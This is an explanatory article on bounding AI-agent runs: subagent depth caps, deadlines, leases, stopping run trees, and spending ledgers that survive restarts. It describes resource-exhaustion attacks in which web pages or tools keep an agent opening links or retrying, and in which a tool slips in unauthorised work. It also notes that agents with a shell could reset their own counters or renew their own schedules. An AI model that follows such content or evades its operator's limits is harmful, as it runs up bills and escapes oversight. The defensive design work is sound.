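In Claude Code, subagents can now nest three layers below the main conversation by default. When nesting was introduced in June 2026, the cap was five, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*. At the limit, Anthropic withholds the tool for starting subagents, so the subagent does the work itself. OpenClaw also removes the tools for starting further runs when a run reaches its depth limit. Removing the tools is better than letting the agent try and fail, since every failed attempt uses a model call.

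Claude Code also limits each session to 20 subagents running at once. An attempt to start another returns an error with an instruction not to retry. Resumed subagents and copies of the conversation that the user starts by hand count toward the limit but aren't checked against it, so the number running can exceed 20. Sessions in a mode called ultracode are exempt. Anthropic states that there is "no limit on the total number of subagents" in a session.

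OpenAI's *Subagents*, as of June 2026, gives Codex a default depth of 1, so subagents can't start their own subagents, and a cap of six open threads. A thread can stay open after its agent finishes, and it counts toward the cap until Codex closes it. OpenAI warns that a greater depth can lead to "repeated fan-out". But even at depth 1, an experimental feature that starts one worker per spreadsheet row would start 1,000 workers for a 1,000-row spreadsheet, a few at a time.

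In June, Codex started subagents only when the user asked for them. OpenAI has since added an Ultra setting for eligible accounts that lets the model delegate work without being asked. The limits matter more at this setting because the user no longer decides when subagents start.

All eight frameworks in Ye and Tan's comparison cap steps, including CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and AutoGen, which Microsoft is merging into its Agent Framework. In 2025, the OpenAI Agents SDK stopped a run with an error after 10 turns by default, and CrewAI's documentation gave a default of 20 iterations, after which the agent had to give its best answer. LangGraph's default in October 2025 was 25 supersteps, judging by an error message that UK59 posted in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*. These defaults may have changed since.

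| Product | What the limit counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Layers of subagents | 3 | The subagent loses the tool for starting others |
| Claude Code | Running subagents in a session | 20 | The attempt fails with an error |
| Claude Code | Turns in one subagent | Optional | The parent receives partial output and can resume the subagent |
| Codex | Layers of subagents | 1 (June 2026) | Children can't start children |
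| Codex | Open threads | 6 (June 2026) | No more threads until one closes |
| LangGraph | Supersteps in one graph run | 25 (October 2025) | The run ends with an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in one run | 10 (2025) | The run ends with an error |
| CrewAI | Iterations of one agent on a task | 20 (2025) | The agent gives its best answer |

LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* advises developers who reach the limit to look for an unintended loop, or to raise the limit if the graph is complex. *Deep Agents*, LangChain's toolkit for long tasks, starts with a limit of 10,000 supersteps, according to the forum post *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?* A limit that high will eventually end an infinite loop, but perhaps not before the loop has become expensive.

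An operator of Claude Code can add the missing lifetime limit with a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and can block it. Hooks in the general settings file also apply inside subagents, so one script can cover the whole session. Each time an agent tries to start a subagent, the script locks a counter, adds one and blocks the call if the total exceeds 50. The script also has to run before calls to the messaging tool, because a message to a finished subagent resumes it. The counter should be stored where the agents can't write, since many of them have a shell and could otherwise reset it.

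## Limiting elapsed time and ending background runs

Cost caps and limits on the number of runs may never stop a run that hangs on an unresponsive server. A time limit will, but operators can measure time in four ways, and the choice determines which runs the limit stops:

- Processor time is the time a computer spends executing the run's own programs. It leaves out the model's work, which happens on the provider's computers.
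- Active time also includes waiting for model replies and tool results, but not waiting for a person or for the next scheduled check.
- Clock time since the start includes every wait.
- A deadline is a fixed moment, such as 17:00 on Friday, after which no run in the tree may continue.

### A two-day wait and a month of polling

An agent might spend 20 minutes preparing a database change, wait two days for a manager's approval and then need another 10 minutes to finish. Scheduled runs on Anthropic's cloud, for example, can stop at a permission prompt and wait until someone answers.

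Another agent checks a service once a minute for 30 days. Each of its 43,200 checks takes two seconds, including 0.05 seconds of processor time.

| Measure | Approval run | Polling run | Effect of a one-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | About a minute | 36 minutes | Stops neither run |
| Active time | 30 minutes | 24 hours | Stops the polling run after 30 hours on the clock |
| Clock time since the start | 48.5 hours | 720 hours | Stops both runs after an hour |

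A deadline three days after the start would let the approval run finish and stop the polling run after 4,320 checks.

A limit on active time suits the approval run best, but it can't end the wait if the manager never answers. The operator should also set a deadline for the answer, perhaps a week away. The harness can also save a checkpoint, end the run and resume it when the manager answers, although some time limits restart from zero when a run resumes.

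The polling run needs a deadline, and it probably shouldn't use a model for every check. At one cent per check, the month of polling would cost $432. An ordinary script can check the service and call the model only when something changes. Claude Code has a tool for this called Monitor, which Anthropic says often uses fewer tokens than repeating a prompt at intervals.

For a single uninterrupted run, limiting the duration is equivalent to setting a deadline. Ye and Tan define the deadline as the starting time plus the permitted duration, and treat the duration as the basic quantity. The two limits differ when a run starts another run, because the new run can count its own duration from zero, while the deadline stays the same. They also differ on a laptop that sleeps. The clock that Linux programs normally use to measure durations stops during sleep, so a one-hour limit set in the evening might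 not run out until the next morning. A deadline passes even while the laptop is asleep, so the harness can stop the run as soon as the laptop wakes.

### Why a timeout on each step is not enough

A timeout limits one operation, such as a model call or a test suite. It catches an operation that hangs, but the next operation gets its own full time limit. With ten minutes per step, a run of 200 steps can last more than 33 hours. If the harness tries each step up to three times, the run can last 100 hours, and without a step cap it can continue indefinitely. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks and found that none had an overall deadline, though all eight have timeouts.

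Some timeouts limit only how long a parent agent waits for its child agents. In Docker's agent kit, the timeout for waiting on a group of background agents is five minutes by default and an hour at most. The parent then stops waiting, but it has to use a separate tool to stop the agents. OpenClaw lets operators limit how long a child may run, but the default is zero, which means no limit.

When a tree has a deadline, the harness should limit each step to its usual timeout or the time left, whichever is shorter. Otherwise, a step with a ten-minute timeout that starts one minute before the deadline could run nine minutes past it.

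### Passing the deadline to every child

Suppose the first run has 60 minutes and starts a child after 50. If the child gets a fresh 60 minutes, the tree can continue until minute 110. If the child also starts a child after 50 minutes, and so on, a run at depth *d* can continue until minute

60 + 50*d*.

At depth 3, that is minute 210, even though no run has exceeded its 60 minutes.

If the child instead receives its parent's deadline, it has ten minutes, and anything it starts has to finish within the same ten minutes. A child can also have a shorter limit of its own. The harness then calculates

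child's deadline = min(parent's deadline, current time + child's own limit).

If a parent has to stop at minute 60, a child that starts at minute 50 with a five-minute limit has to stop at minute 55, and one with a 60-minute limit has to stop at minute 60. The parent also needs time to use the result. If writing the summary takes two minutes, the parent should give the child only eight of the remaining ten.

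Programmers have long dealt with the same problem in programs that call one another over a network. gRPC is a widely used system for such calls. In an example from gRPC's *Deadlines*, an app asks a server for a user's profile at 13:00:00 and allows two seconds. The server works for half a second, then asks a billing server for the user's transactions and allows the remaining 1.5 seconds. At 13:00:02 the app gives up, and both servers cancel their work.

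gRPC sends the time remaining rather than the deadline itself, because the clocks of two servers may disagree. That works for calls that arrive within milliseconds, but a child run may wait in a queue. If a child receives an allowance of ten minutes at minute 50 and doesn't start until minute 58, it could continue until minute 68. The harness should subtract the time in the queue, or keep the deadlines for the whole tree on one clock.

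gRPC passes deadlines on by default in Java and Go, but in C++ the programmer has to turn this on. Microsoft calls passing them on by hand cumbersome, since the programmer has to add the deadline to every call. In an agent system, the harness should pass deadlines on, because a model that sets its subtasks' deadlines may omit one or choose a later time.

### What a run tree can spend before its deadline

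A deadline limits how long a tree can spend money, but not how fast. A run that makes two ten-cent calls a minute costs $12 an hour. Three hundred such runs cost $60 a minute, or $3,600 by a one-hour deadline. Shortening the deadline to ten minutes would still allow $600. An agent can also delete a database table in a second, or rent a server that continues to incur charges after the deadline.

### How runs lose their parents

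An orphan run is a child run that is still active after its parent has ended. This can happen when the parent starts a background review and finishes without waiting for it, or waits five minutes and then writes its report without the child's result. It can also happen when the parent crashes or a person stops it. In each case, the child can keep reading files and using tokens, though perhaps nobody will read its report.

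Some systems deliberately let a child agent keep running after its parent finishes or times out, as OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes. OpenClaw can deliver the child's result late, so the work may still be useful. But children have no time limit by default and can keep running indefinitely.

Counting active runs doesn't reliably find orphans. If OpenClaw can't verify which program is executing an unfinished run, it stops counting the run as active after two hours or after the run's configured time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. This keeps crashed runs from counting toward the limit on active children forever, but it doesn't end a run that is still working. The parent of such a run could then start another and exceed the limit.

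Claude Code keeps background sessions running with a separate program called the supervisor. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* states that "Detaching never stops a background session", so a user who presses Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt, expecting to quit, leaves the session running. The supervisor stops a session's process about an hour after the session finishes if nobody is attached. A session that is still working keeps its process, and a running subagent counts as work, so this cleanup doesn't stop an agent stuck in a loop.

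### Leases

A lease is permission to continue that lapses unless someone renews it. Networks lend addresses to computers this way. A laptop that leaves a café doesn't have to give its address back, because the network can reassign the address when the lease runs out. A five-minute lease on a background run could work as follows:

1. When the run starts at 12:00, the harness records that it may continue until 12:05.
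2. Every minute, the harness checks whether the parent is still active and still needs the result. If so, it extends the lease to five minutes from that moment.
3. The harness checks the lease before each step and sets a timer for steps already under way. If the lease lapses, it stops the run.

If the parent crashes at 12:30, just after a renewal, the child stops by 12:35 without anyone having to find it. Twenty orphans that each cost 20 cents a minute could cost up to $20 in those five minutes. A shorter lease would reduce the waste, but it might also stop healthy runs during a brief network failure. With a five-minute lease renewed every minute, a run can miss three renewals in a row and still continue.

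Something outside the run has to renew its lease. Many programs send a heartbeat, a regular signal that they are still working, but a heartbeat doesn't show that anybody wants the work. The looping agent that cost Albergotti nearly $500 could have sent heartbeats the whole time, and if those had renewed its lease, the lease would never have lapsed.

The parent's harness is a good choice to renew a child's lease because it can detect whether the parent is still waiting. But the parent may be stuck too, so a service or person outside the tree has to renew the first run's lease. A service could check whether the task is still open, or a person could confirm once a day that the work should continue. People may confirm out of habit, so the tree still needs a deadline that no renewal can extend.

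Leases in a tree can add up just as fresh time limits do. Suppose the first run's lease lapses at 12:05. Its child may get a five-minute renewal just before then, the grandchild may get another just before the child's lease lapses, and so on, so a run at depth 3 could continue until 12:20. If the harness never lets a child's lease outlast its parent's, the whole tree stops by 12:05.

Claude Code has a feature in which the agent renews its own permission to continue. In what Anthropic calls a self-paced loop, Claude repeats a prompt and chooses when to wake next, between one minute and one hour later. If Claude neither sets a time nor ends the loop, Claude Code wakes it once more after about 20 minutes, and ends the loop if Claude still doesn't set a time. This stops loops that the agent has abandoned, but an agent that keeps setting a new time can continue until the loop expires, seven days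 after its creation.

### Schedules need an expiry date

A schedule that starts new runs has no limit on its total cost, however small each run is. An hourly review with a $2 cap can cost $17,520 a year, because each review starts a new tree with fresh limits. If the schedule expires after 30 days, it can start at most 720 reviews and spend at most $1,440, and anyone who still wants the reviews has to renew it.

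Claude Code's `/loop` command, which repeats a prompt within a session, has such an expiry. Recurring tasks originally deleted themselves after three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. They now last seven days, then run one last time and delete themselves. A task set for every minute can therefore run about 10,080 times. A session can hold up to 50 tasks.

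Claude Code doesn't make up for missed runs of scheduled tasks. If a task falls due several times while Claude is busy, it runs once when Claude is free. If Claude Code made up for every missed run, a task scheduled every minute would have 60 runs waiting after an hour-long request. A task restored with a resumed session also doesn't make up for the runs it missed while the session was closed.

If a task has to last longer than a week, Anthropic advises cancelling it and creating it again before it expires. Claude has tools for both, so expiry alone doesn't prevent an agent from renewing its own schedule. An operator can use a hook, like the one that counts subagents, to block the tool that creates tasks. A setting also disables the scheduler and stops existing tasks from running.

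Anthropic also runs scheduled tasks on its own servers, where they don't depend on an open session. A recurring task can run at most once an hour and normally starts a new session each time. One-off tasks turn themselves off after they run. For recurring tasks, Anthropic describes a pause switch and a delete button but no expiry date. Its hourly limits on how many runs can start don't cap the total number of runs. A task also turns off after 72 hours without a connection to GitHub, but other tasks need that connection, so few operators would want to break it to end a schedule. An operator who uses these schedules should keep a list of them with an end date for each.

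Schedules in Anthropic's desktop app run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. This reduces the resources they can use overnight but doesn't give them an end date.

### Stopping a run tree in order

When a deadline passes or a person presses stop, the harness has to end every run in the tree. Killing only the first run usually leaves its children running, and may destroy the only list of what it started. It may not even stop the first run. Claude Code's supervisor, for example, restarts a session's process if it exits unexpectedly. The supervisor doesn't restart sessions that a user moved to the background and then killed, but the stop command is a safer way to end any session.

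The harness can't simply cancel runs from a list either. Suppose it lists the 21 runs in the file-review example and cancels them one at a time. Meanwhile, one reviewer starts a verifier that isn't on the list, or the parent finds that a reviewer has failed and starts a replacement. To prevent this, the harness should proceed in this order:

1. It forbids new runs. It marks the tree ID as closed, so that every request for a child, a retry or a resumption fails. It also removes the tree's waiting runs from the queue and turns off any schedules the tree has created.
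2. It cancels all descendants. It finds every run with the tree ID, asks each one to stop, and after perhaps 30 seconds forces the rest to stop. If it can't reach a machine, it can revoke the access key the runs there are using, which at least ends their model calls.
3. It stops outside jobs, such as tests on a shared server and rented containers. These may continue after the run that started them has ended, so the harness needs a record of each job and how to cancel it.
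4. It confirms that nothing remains. A server may accept a request to cancel a job and then fail to cancel it, so the harness has to ask each system what is still active. New charges in the ledger also show that something is still running.

Linux can combine the first two steps for processes on one machine. Since 2021, an administrator has been able to kill a control group and any groups nested inside it with one command. The kernel also kills processes that fork during the kill.

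OpenClaw follows much of this order. When a user stops a parent run, OpenClaw cancels the run's children and their descendants, including any still queued. It also cancels pending deliveries of results, which could wake the parent and start the work again under a new run ID. If some cancellations fail, it reports an error, and its `/stop` command shows how many children were stopped and how many were not. After a restart, it resumes runs that the restart interrupted, but not runs that a user stopped.

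OpenClaw leaves shell commands running if an agent deliberately started them in the background. Typing `/stop` in the chat cancels the active child tree, but the programming command `chat.abort` cancels the children only if the caller names a run.

In Claude Code, the following actions affect a background session differently, according to Anthropic:

| Action or event | Effect on a background session |
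|---|---|
| The user closes the terminal or types `/exit` | It keeps running |
| The computer sleeps | It continues when the computer wakes |
| The computer shuts down | It stops, but can resume when the user opens it or replies |
| The user runs `claude stop` | It stops, but can resume later |
| The user deletes the session | It ends, along with any work carried over from earlier processes |
| The user runs `claude daemon stop --any` | The supervisor stops, along with all the background sessions it hosts |

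Deleting a session has this wider effect because some work can outlive the process that started it. When a session's process stops or restarts, its background subagents and the shell commands Claude started in that session carry over to the next process, unless a setting makes them stop with the old one. The screen that lists background sessions doesn't show their subagents separately, so the user can't confirm there that a whole tree has ended. To check, the user can run `/tasks` inside the session, which lists background work and lets the user stop individual items.

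### What an abrupt stop leaves half done

A forced stop can interrupt an agent at any point. A coding agent may have renamed a function in only 12 of 20 files, so the program no longer runs. It may also leave a half-copied database table, or a lock that keeps other programs from using a file.

A grace period lets a run finish an edit, save a checkpoint and release its locks. A runaway agent could use the period to keep looping, so the harness should keep it short and allow only cleanup actions. With a 60-minute deadline, the harness could block new work at minute 55 and force the remaining runs to stop at minute 60.

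Requests to other systems are harder to clean up. Suppose a run sends a bank's server a request to pay an invoice, and the harness kills the run before the reply arrives. The payment may have gone through, so if another run tries again, the company may pay twice. Zhang's Agent libOS records the intended action before sending such a request. If it crashes before the result arrives, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the request automatically. It can request a receipt if the provider's interface supports this, and it can flag the task for a person's attention. A harness that forces runs to stop needs a similar record, because the outcome of their last requests may be unknown.

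Claude Code instructs Claude to commit its code changes before finishing a background session, and to push them if the repository has a remote copy. An agent that a user stops midway may not have committed its changes. If the user then deletes the session from the list, Claude Code also deletes the separate working copy it made for the session, including any uncommitted changes. The shell command `claude rm` keeps the working copy if it has uncommitted changes. Anthropic advises users to commit anything they want to keep before deleting a session, so it is best to stop a runaway agent's session and inspect its files before deleting the session.

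## Keeping limits in force when a run resumes

Resuming a stopped run from its checkpoint may unintentionally give it a fresh allowance. Suppose a run has a $10 cap, and the harness counts its spending from zero each time it starts. Twenty starts can then cost $200, and a harness that automatically restarts crashed runs can easily reach twenty in a night. If the run also starts four children each time, each with its own $10 cap, the total can reach 20 × 5 × $10 = $1,000. The dollar cap in Anthropic's agent toolkit would allow the $200, because its count resets when a session resumes. It would not allow the $1,000, because it also covers what subagents spend.

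### Three ways to lose count

Suppose a run with a $10 cap saves a checkpoint when it has spent $4, and crashes at $9.

Suppose a run with a $10 limit crashes after spending $9. If the harness keeps the running total only in memory, the crash erases it. The resumed run then starts counting from zero and can spend another $10, for a total of $19.

Saving the count in the checkpoint prevents this but causes another problem. When the harness restores the checkpoint, the count goes back to $4, although the provider has already charged $9. If the run crashes at the same place every time, each attempt spends $5 that the next restore erases from the count. After 20 crashes the operator owes $4 + 20 × $5 = $104, but the count has never exceeded $9.

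The remaining budget also multiplies when two runs start from the same checkpoint. Each has $6 left, so together with the $4 already spent they can cost $16. If a checkpoint records *s* of a cap *B* as spent, *k* runs that start from it can bring the total to

*s* + *k*(*B* − *s*).

Ten such runs could cost $64. This can happen without any crash, for example when a user forks a session to try two approaches. It can also happen when two servers each mark the same run as dead and restart it.

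### A ledger outside the checkpoint

All three faults disappear if the checkpoint contains no balance. The harness instead keeps one ledger for the whole run tree, in a place that restoring a checkpoint doesn't affect:

1. When the first run starts, the harness creates the ledger under the tree ID.
2. Each checkpoint contains the tree ID but no amounts.
3. When a run resumes, the harness looks up its tree ID and reads the ledger. If the tree has spent $9 of its $10, the resumed run has $1, however old the checkpoint is.
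4. Two runs from one checkpoint draw on the same ledger, so they share that $1.

The harness should never subtract a settled cost from the recorded spending, though it can release the unused part of a reservation. To give a run more money, the operator raises the limit instead of reducing the recorded spending. Each entry also needs a unique ID, so that if the harness crashes while settling a call and settles it again after the restart, it doesn't count the cost twice.

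The same ledger can hold the number of runs the tree has started, its active time and its failed attempts. It should also hold the deadline.

A ledger can lose recent usage if it is stored somewhere that can be rolled back. If a counter file is part of the agent's code repository, checking out an earlier commit can bring back an earlier count. Restoring the agent's virtual machine from a snapshot reverts a ledger stored on it, and restoring a database from a backup reverts a ledger stored there. After such a restore, the harness can correct the ledger from the provider's usage records, which nothing on the operator's side can revert.

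### Counters that only go up

Designers of secure hardware have faced the same problem with passcodes. A phone that locks after ten wrong guesses has to store the number of wrong guesses. If that number is in ordinary flash memory, a thief can copy the memory, make a few guesses, restore the copy and guess again. Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge demonstrated this attack on an iPhone 5c in 2016. With five guesses between restores, a thief could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 2,000 restores.

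The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in a protected chip that can increase but not decrease. Even if the thief restores everything else in the phone, the next wrong guess adds to the same count. Phones do clear the count after a correct passcode, but the thief doesn't have one. The chip should add one before it checks each guess, because otherwise the thief could cut the power after a wrong guess and before the chip recorded it. Reserving money before a model call serves the same purpose.

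Many PCs contain a TPM, a security chip that prevents anyone from resetting a counter by deleting and recreating it. The new counter starts no lower than the highest value any deleted counter had reached. An agent harness can get a similar effect by never reusing a tree ID and by refusing to resume a checkpoint whose ledger is missing.

Most operators can keep limits in force across resumes with an ordinary database instead of a special chip, as long as the agent can't write to the database and nobody restores it along with the agent's files.

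### What Kubernetes, LangGraph and Temporal count

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on groups of machines. It calls a task that should run to completion a Job, and a Job can have a time limit. According to Kubernetes' *Jobs*, the limit covers the whole Job, however many times Kubernetes restarts the program after a failure. But if someone suspends the Job and later resumes it, the timer starts again from zero. Kubeflow's *Configure TrainJob Lifecycle* describes the same reset on each resumption for jobs that train machine-learning models.

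Kubernetes deliberately resets a Job's timer when the Job resumes. *KEP-2232* (2020), the design document for suspension, tells users to read the limit as the time a Job can be "continuously active". In one of its examples, the owner of a job that takes several days suspends it every morning and resumes it at night, when servers are cheaper. If this job had a 12-hour limit and ran 10 hours a night, it would never reach the limit and could run for 300 hours over 30 nights. If the timer kept its value across suspensions, the job would end two hours into the second night. The limit therefore catches a job that hangs during one night but doesn't control its total running time. Kubernetes does preserve a job's progress across a suspension, since the finished parts still count as finished.

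The Kubernetes documentation also warns that the same program may sometimes start twice, even if the Job specifies only one copy. Two copies of an agent could then work from the same checkpoint, which is a good reason to have both draw on a shared ledger.

LangGraph's step limit applies to what LangChain calls "a single execution". LangGraph groups the checkpoints of a series of runs into a thread, and a developer can continue a thread after the limit has ended a run. According to a reply to nirgi on LangChain's forum, the developer calls the agent again with the same thread ID and no new input, and the agent continues from its last checkpoint. The reply's example also raises the limit from 50 supersteps to 200. For agents that save checkpoints, the reply describes the error raised at the limit as "a pause". A script that catches the error and calls the agent again each time would leave the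 agent with no overall step limit.

LangChain's *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* describes two limits on model calls. The count for the run limit resets with each run, while the count for the thread limit carries over from one run to the next. Its example allows 10 calls per thread and 5 per run, so two full runs use up the thread's limit. Neither limit applies unless the developer sets it. According to a reply to the forum post *I am gonna use langchain builtin middleware in custom state graph*, developers who build a graph by hand have to keep both counts in its state themselves.

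The thread limit solves the problem of the lost count, but it may not hold if a thread returns to an older checkpoint. LangChain keeps the count in the agent's state, which checkpoints save. A developer can replay an old checkpoint or fork it with changes, and LangChain explains that in both cases the steps after the checkpoint run again with new model calls. If the old count is restored with the rest of the state, a thread that returns to a checkpoint with 4 of its 10 calls used can make another 6 each time. This is an inference from the design. An operator can test it by letting an agent reach its limit and then replaying an earlier checkpoint.

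Temporal, a platform for long-running programs, has a run timeout that limits a single run and an execution timeout that limits a whole chain of runs, including retries. It records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. A chain forms when a program ends its run and continues in a new one under the same ID, which keeps the record of past steps from growing too long. With a run timeout of one hour and an execution timeout of 24 hours, a program that moves to a new run every 50 minutes has to stop during its 29th run. The execution timeout is unlimited by default, so if a developer sets only the run timeout, the chain can continue indefinitely. Both settings limit only time, so a cost cap would need a separate record of spending.

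### The call in flight when a run crashes

Even a ledger outside the checkpoint can miss a call. If the harness writes to the ledger only when a reply arrives, and crashes while waiting for one, the ledger has no record of the call. The provider may still charge for it, and the resumed run, which never received the reply, makes the call again. If the harness saves the reservation before sending the call, that record shows after the restart that a call may have been made, but not whether the request reached the provider or what it cost.

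Agent libOS records an action before sending it to a provider, so if it finds no record after a crash, it hadn't sent the action. If there is a record but the outcome is unclear, it charges the maximum, as usual. Under Zhang's rules, a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process never counts as proof that nothing happened. Agent libOS checks any receipts from the provider before settling old reservations, because the receipts may determine which reservations to release. No run continues until the old reservations are settled.

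Charging each interrupted call at its maximum cost keeps the run under its cap but can use up the budget quickly. If the harness crashes while twenty reviewers each have a call in flight that could cost up to $0.60, it charges $12 to a $20 budget, although the calls may have cost much less. An operator can correct the charge later if the provider's usage records identify individual calls.

A resumed run usually needs the missing reply, so Agent libOS's rule against automatically repeating such actions can delay a task until a person steps in. The rule makes sense for a payment or an email, but repeating a model call usually does no harm beyond its cost, so another harness could allow it as a new call with a new reservation. If a run crashed three times during a $0.60 call, the ledger would show $1.80 for the lost calls plus the cost of the successful one, so a run that kept crashing would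 eventually reach its cap.

Agent libOS also prevents forks from duplicating a budget. When a run forks from a checkpoint, the system reserves the checkpoint's stored budget from the current parent's remaining budget. If the checkpoint stores a budget of 600,000 tokens and the parent has 800,000 free, the first fork leaves the parent with 200,000, which is too little for a second fork. The fork also discards model actions that were pending when the checkpoint was saved, and it doesn't regain permissions that have since expired or been revoked.

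Zhang tested recovery by crashing the system at six points in this procedure, while a separate ledger recorded what the provider had received. In all six cases, the system had sent the action no more than once after restarting, and a second restart left its records unchanged. In a larger test with 100,000 recorded actions, it found and reconciled all 1,000 that were still pending. Zhang designed the system and also chose the crash points, so the crash tests show that the rules work where Zhang expected trouble. Zhang doesn't claim that every action happens exactly once, and a provider that breaks its side of the arrangement could still carry out an action twice.

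### Restarting runs automatically

A harness that restarts crashed runs should wait longer after each failure. With exponential backoff, the wait doubles every time. Kubernetes waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of six minutes. Many systems also add a random delay, so that twenty reviewers that failed together don't all retry at once.

Backoff slows spending but doesn't limit the total. A run that restarts every six minutes makes 240 attempts a day, which cost $480 at $2 each. The harness therefore also needs a limit on attempts. Kubernetes allows six retries by default, after which the Job fails permanently and a person has to intervene.

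Some failures justify fewer retries than others. Kubernetes lets users name error codes that end a Job at once, such as those that indicate a software bug. Users can also exclude from the retry count failures that the cluster causes, such as when it removes a program from a machine to make room for a more important one. An agent harness could stop retrying when an access key is invalid, since every further attempt would fail too, and not count failures caused by a provider outage. It would still need a deadline, because uncounted failures could recur indefinitely.

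When several layers of software each limit attempts, their limits multiply. Large web services therefore also use a retry budget, which limits retries as a share of all requests. Google has described a rule for its own services that lets a client retry only while retries stay below 10% of its requests. If every request fails, three attempts per request triple the load on the failing server, while the 10% rule limits it to about 1.1 times normal.

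A harness could apply the same rule to money, so that a run tree that has spent $15 on first attempts could spend $1.50 on repeats. It would also need a small fixed allowance, perhaps three retries, because otherwise a tree that had made only five calls couldn't repeat any of them.

### Requiring progress between restarts

A job that crashes often may still be doing useful work, depending on how much it has to repeat. Suppose crashes occur at random at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and the work between two checkpoints takes *T* hours. The average time needed to get from one checkpoint to the next, including failed attempts, is

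(*e*^(*λT*) − 1)/*λ*.

For a task that needs four hours of work, costs $10 an hour and crashes about once an hour, the averages are:

| Checkpoints | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 hours | $536 |
| Every hour | 6.9 hours | $69 |
| Every 15 minutes | 4.5 hours | $45 |

Checkpoints can be further apart than a developer expects. According to LangChain, a LangGraph parent by default treats all the work of a nested graph as a single superstep with one checkpoint. Returning to a point before that work therefore repeats all of it.

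The harness can stop restarting a run that makes no progress, but it needs a suitable way to measure progress. According to *Jobs & CronJobs*, a Kubernetes tutorial, the backoff resets when a program has run for about ten minutes before failing. This treats running time as a sign of progress, but an agent in a loop can run for ten minutes without achieving anything. The number of files reviewed or tests passed is a better measure because the harness can check it without relying on the agent's account.

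If a task consists of *M* such units and the harness stops the task after *r* consecutive runs that complete no new unit, the task can take at most *rM* runs, including the first. For the twenty file reviews with *r* = 3, that is 60 runs.

The harness has to compare each run with the best result the tree has ever reached, and keep that figure in the ledger. If it compared each run with its checkpoint, a run that repeatedly went from 12 files to 14, crashed and returned to 12 would appear to make progress every time. The measure of progress also needs a fixed maximum. An agent can keep adding lines of code indefinitely, so counting lines would not limit the number of runs. An agent can also satisfy a weak measure with poor work, such as by marking a file as reviewed after reading only its first page.

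### When a strict limit stops a useful job

Limits that stay in force across resumptions can end jobs that should continue. By default, Kubernetes retries a failed Job six times, and the waits before those retries add up to ten and a half minutes. If an agent fails immediately at every start because its model provider is down, a 15-minute outage can end the Job permanently. A $50 cap may also stop a three-day database migration an hour before it would have finished, and an incomplete migration may be useless. A cap that reset at each resumption would have let the migration finish.

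An operator can avoid this loss by granting an extension. The ledger stays at $50, the operator raises the limit to $70, and the harness records who approved the change, when and why. If the migration ends up costing $68, the ledger will show the full cost and the reason for the extension. If the operator had reset the count instead, it would show only $18.

The harness should record the extension as a new limit of $70 rather than an increase of $20. If a slow connection causes the approver's browser to send the request twice, the limit is still $70. The harness should also accept extensions only from people, since a limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it.

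Extending a job's limit helps only if the stopped job keeps its work, as it does under Anthropic's session budgets. A job that reaches its limit at night may have to wait until morning for approval. For most jobs, the delay will do less harm than letting a looping agent run unattended all night. If a job has to finish by morning, the operator can approve a higher limit before going home.

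## Inputs designed to exhaust an agent's resources

The overruns on record were accidents, but an attacker can also cause one deliberately. In a resource exhaustion attack, someone makes a system consume far more than its proper work requires. The attacker may want to:

- run up the victim's bill, which security researchers call denial of wallet;
- stop the victim's service, by using up a budget, a quota or the computing capacity that other users need; or
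- use the victim's account for the attacker's own work.

An attack that runs up the bill of an agent without a cap can stop the service of an agent that has one.

Using someone else's account usually starts with a stolen access key. The attacker runs large workloads and the victim pays, as TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* describes. These calls bypass the harness, so only a cap on the key or the account limits them. An attacker can also divert an agent without stealing a key. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites LeechHijack, an attack in which a tool slips unauthorised work into an agent's ordinary task. The model calls for that work go through the harness and count towards the run's budget.

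### How content keeps an agent working

The attacker only has to control something the agent reads, such as a web page or the output of a tool. Suppose an agent researching a subject opens a page that lists ten related articles. It opens those too, and each lists ten more. After three rounds it has opened 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 pages. A website can generate such pages automatically, so the links never run out. The agent keeps opening them because each page looks relevant and its instructions are to be thorough.

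Depth and fan-out limits help only if the agent starts a child run for each page. If a single run opens the pages one after another, the operator needs a limit on tool calls or cost.

A tool can also keep an agent retrying by reporting a temporary fault on every call, or it can return much more text than the question needs. The operator then pays for the extra text again at every later step, as with the research paper in the fifty-step run.

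### OWASP's unbounded consumption

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, calls this problem unbounded consumption. It was tenth on the 2025 list for applications built on language models and rose to sixth on the 2026 list, which OWASP (2026) published in August. The entry covers accidents as well as attacks, and it includes copying a model by sending it huge numbers of queries.

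According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the new entry puts less emphasis on denial of service and more on the difference in cost between attackers and their targets, since attackers can trigger expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves". According to the entry, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, because a single request can now be very expensive. It calls for cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when its consumption looks abnormal.

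In an example that SC Media quotes from the entry, the cost per turn rises from about $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises steadily, the session costs about $25, and another hundred turns would bring the total to about $100. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit, but many such sessions together cost hundreds of dollars.

OWASP compiled the list with hundreds of security experts and drew on research into thousands of incidents. It attributed the higher ranking to the resources and costs involved in tackling the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so the rise doesn't show that attacks have become more common.

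### Forcepoint's simulation

In September 2026 the security company Forcepoint simulated the endless list of related topics. A research agent without limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with a call budget, a depth limit and a circuit breaker made one call, which cost $0.02.

The $10 comes from multiplying two numbers Forcepoint chose for the demonstration, a ceiling of 500 calls and a price of two cents per call. With a ceiling of 5,000 calls, the same agent would have cost $100. Forcepoint also simulated the lookups, and it told SC Media that it hadn't yet seen this attack in practice. The company sells security products, so it has a reason to publicise the risk.

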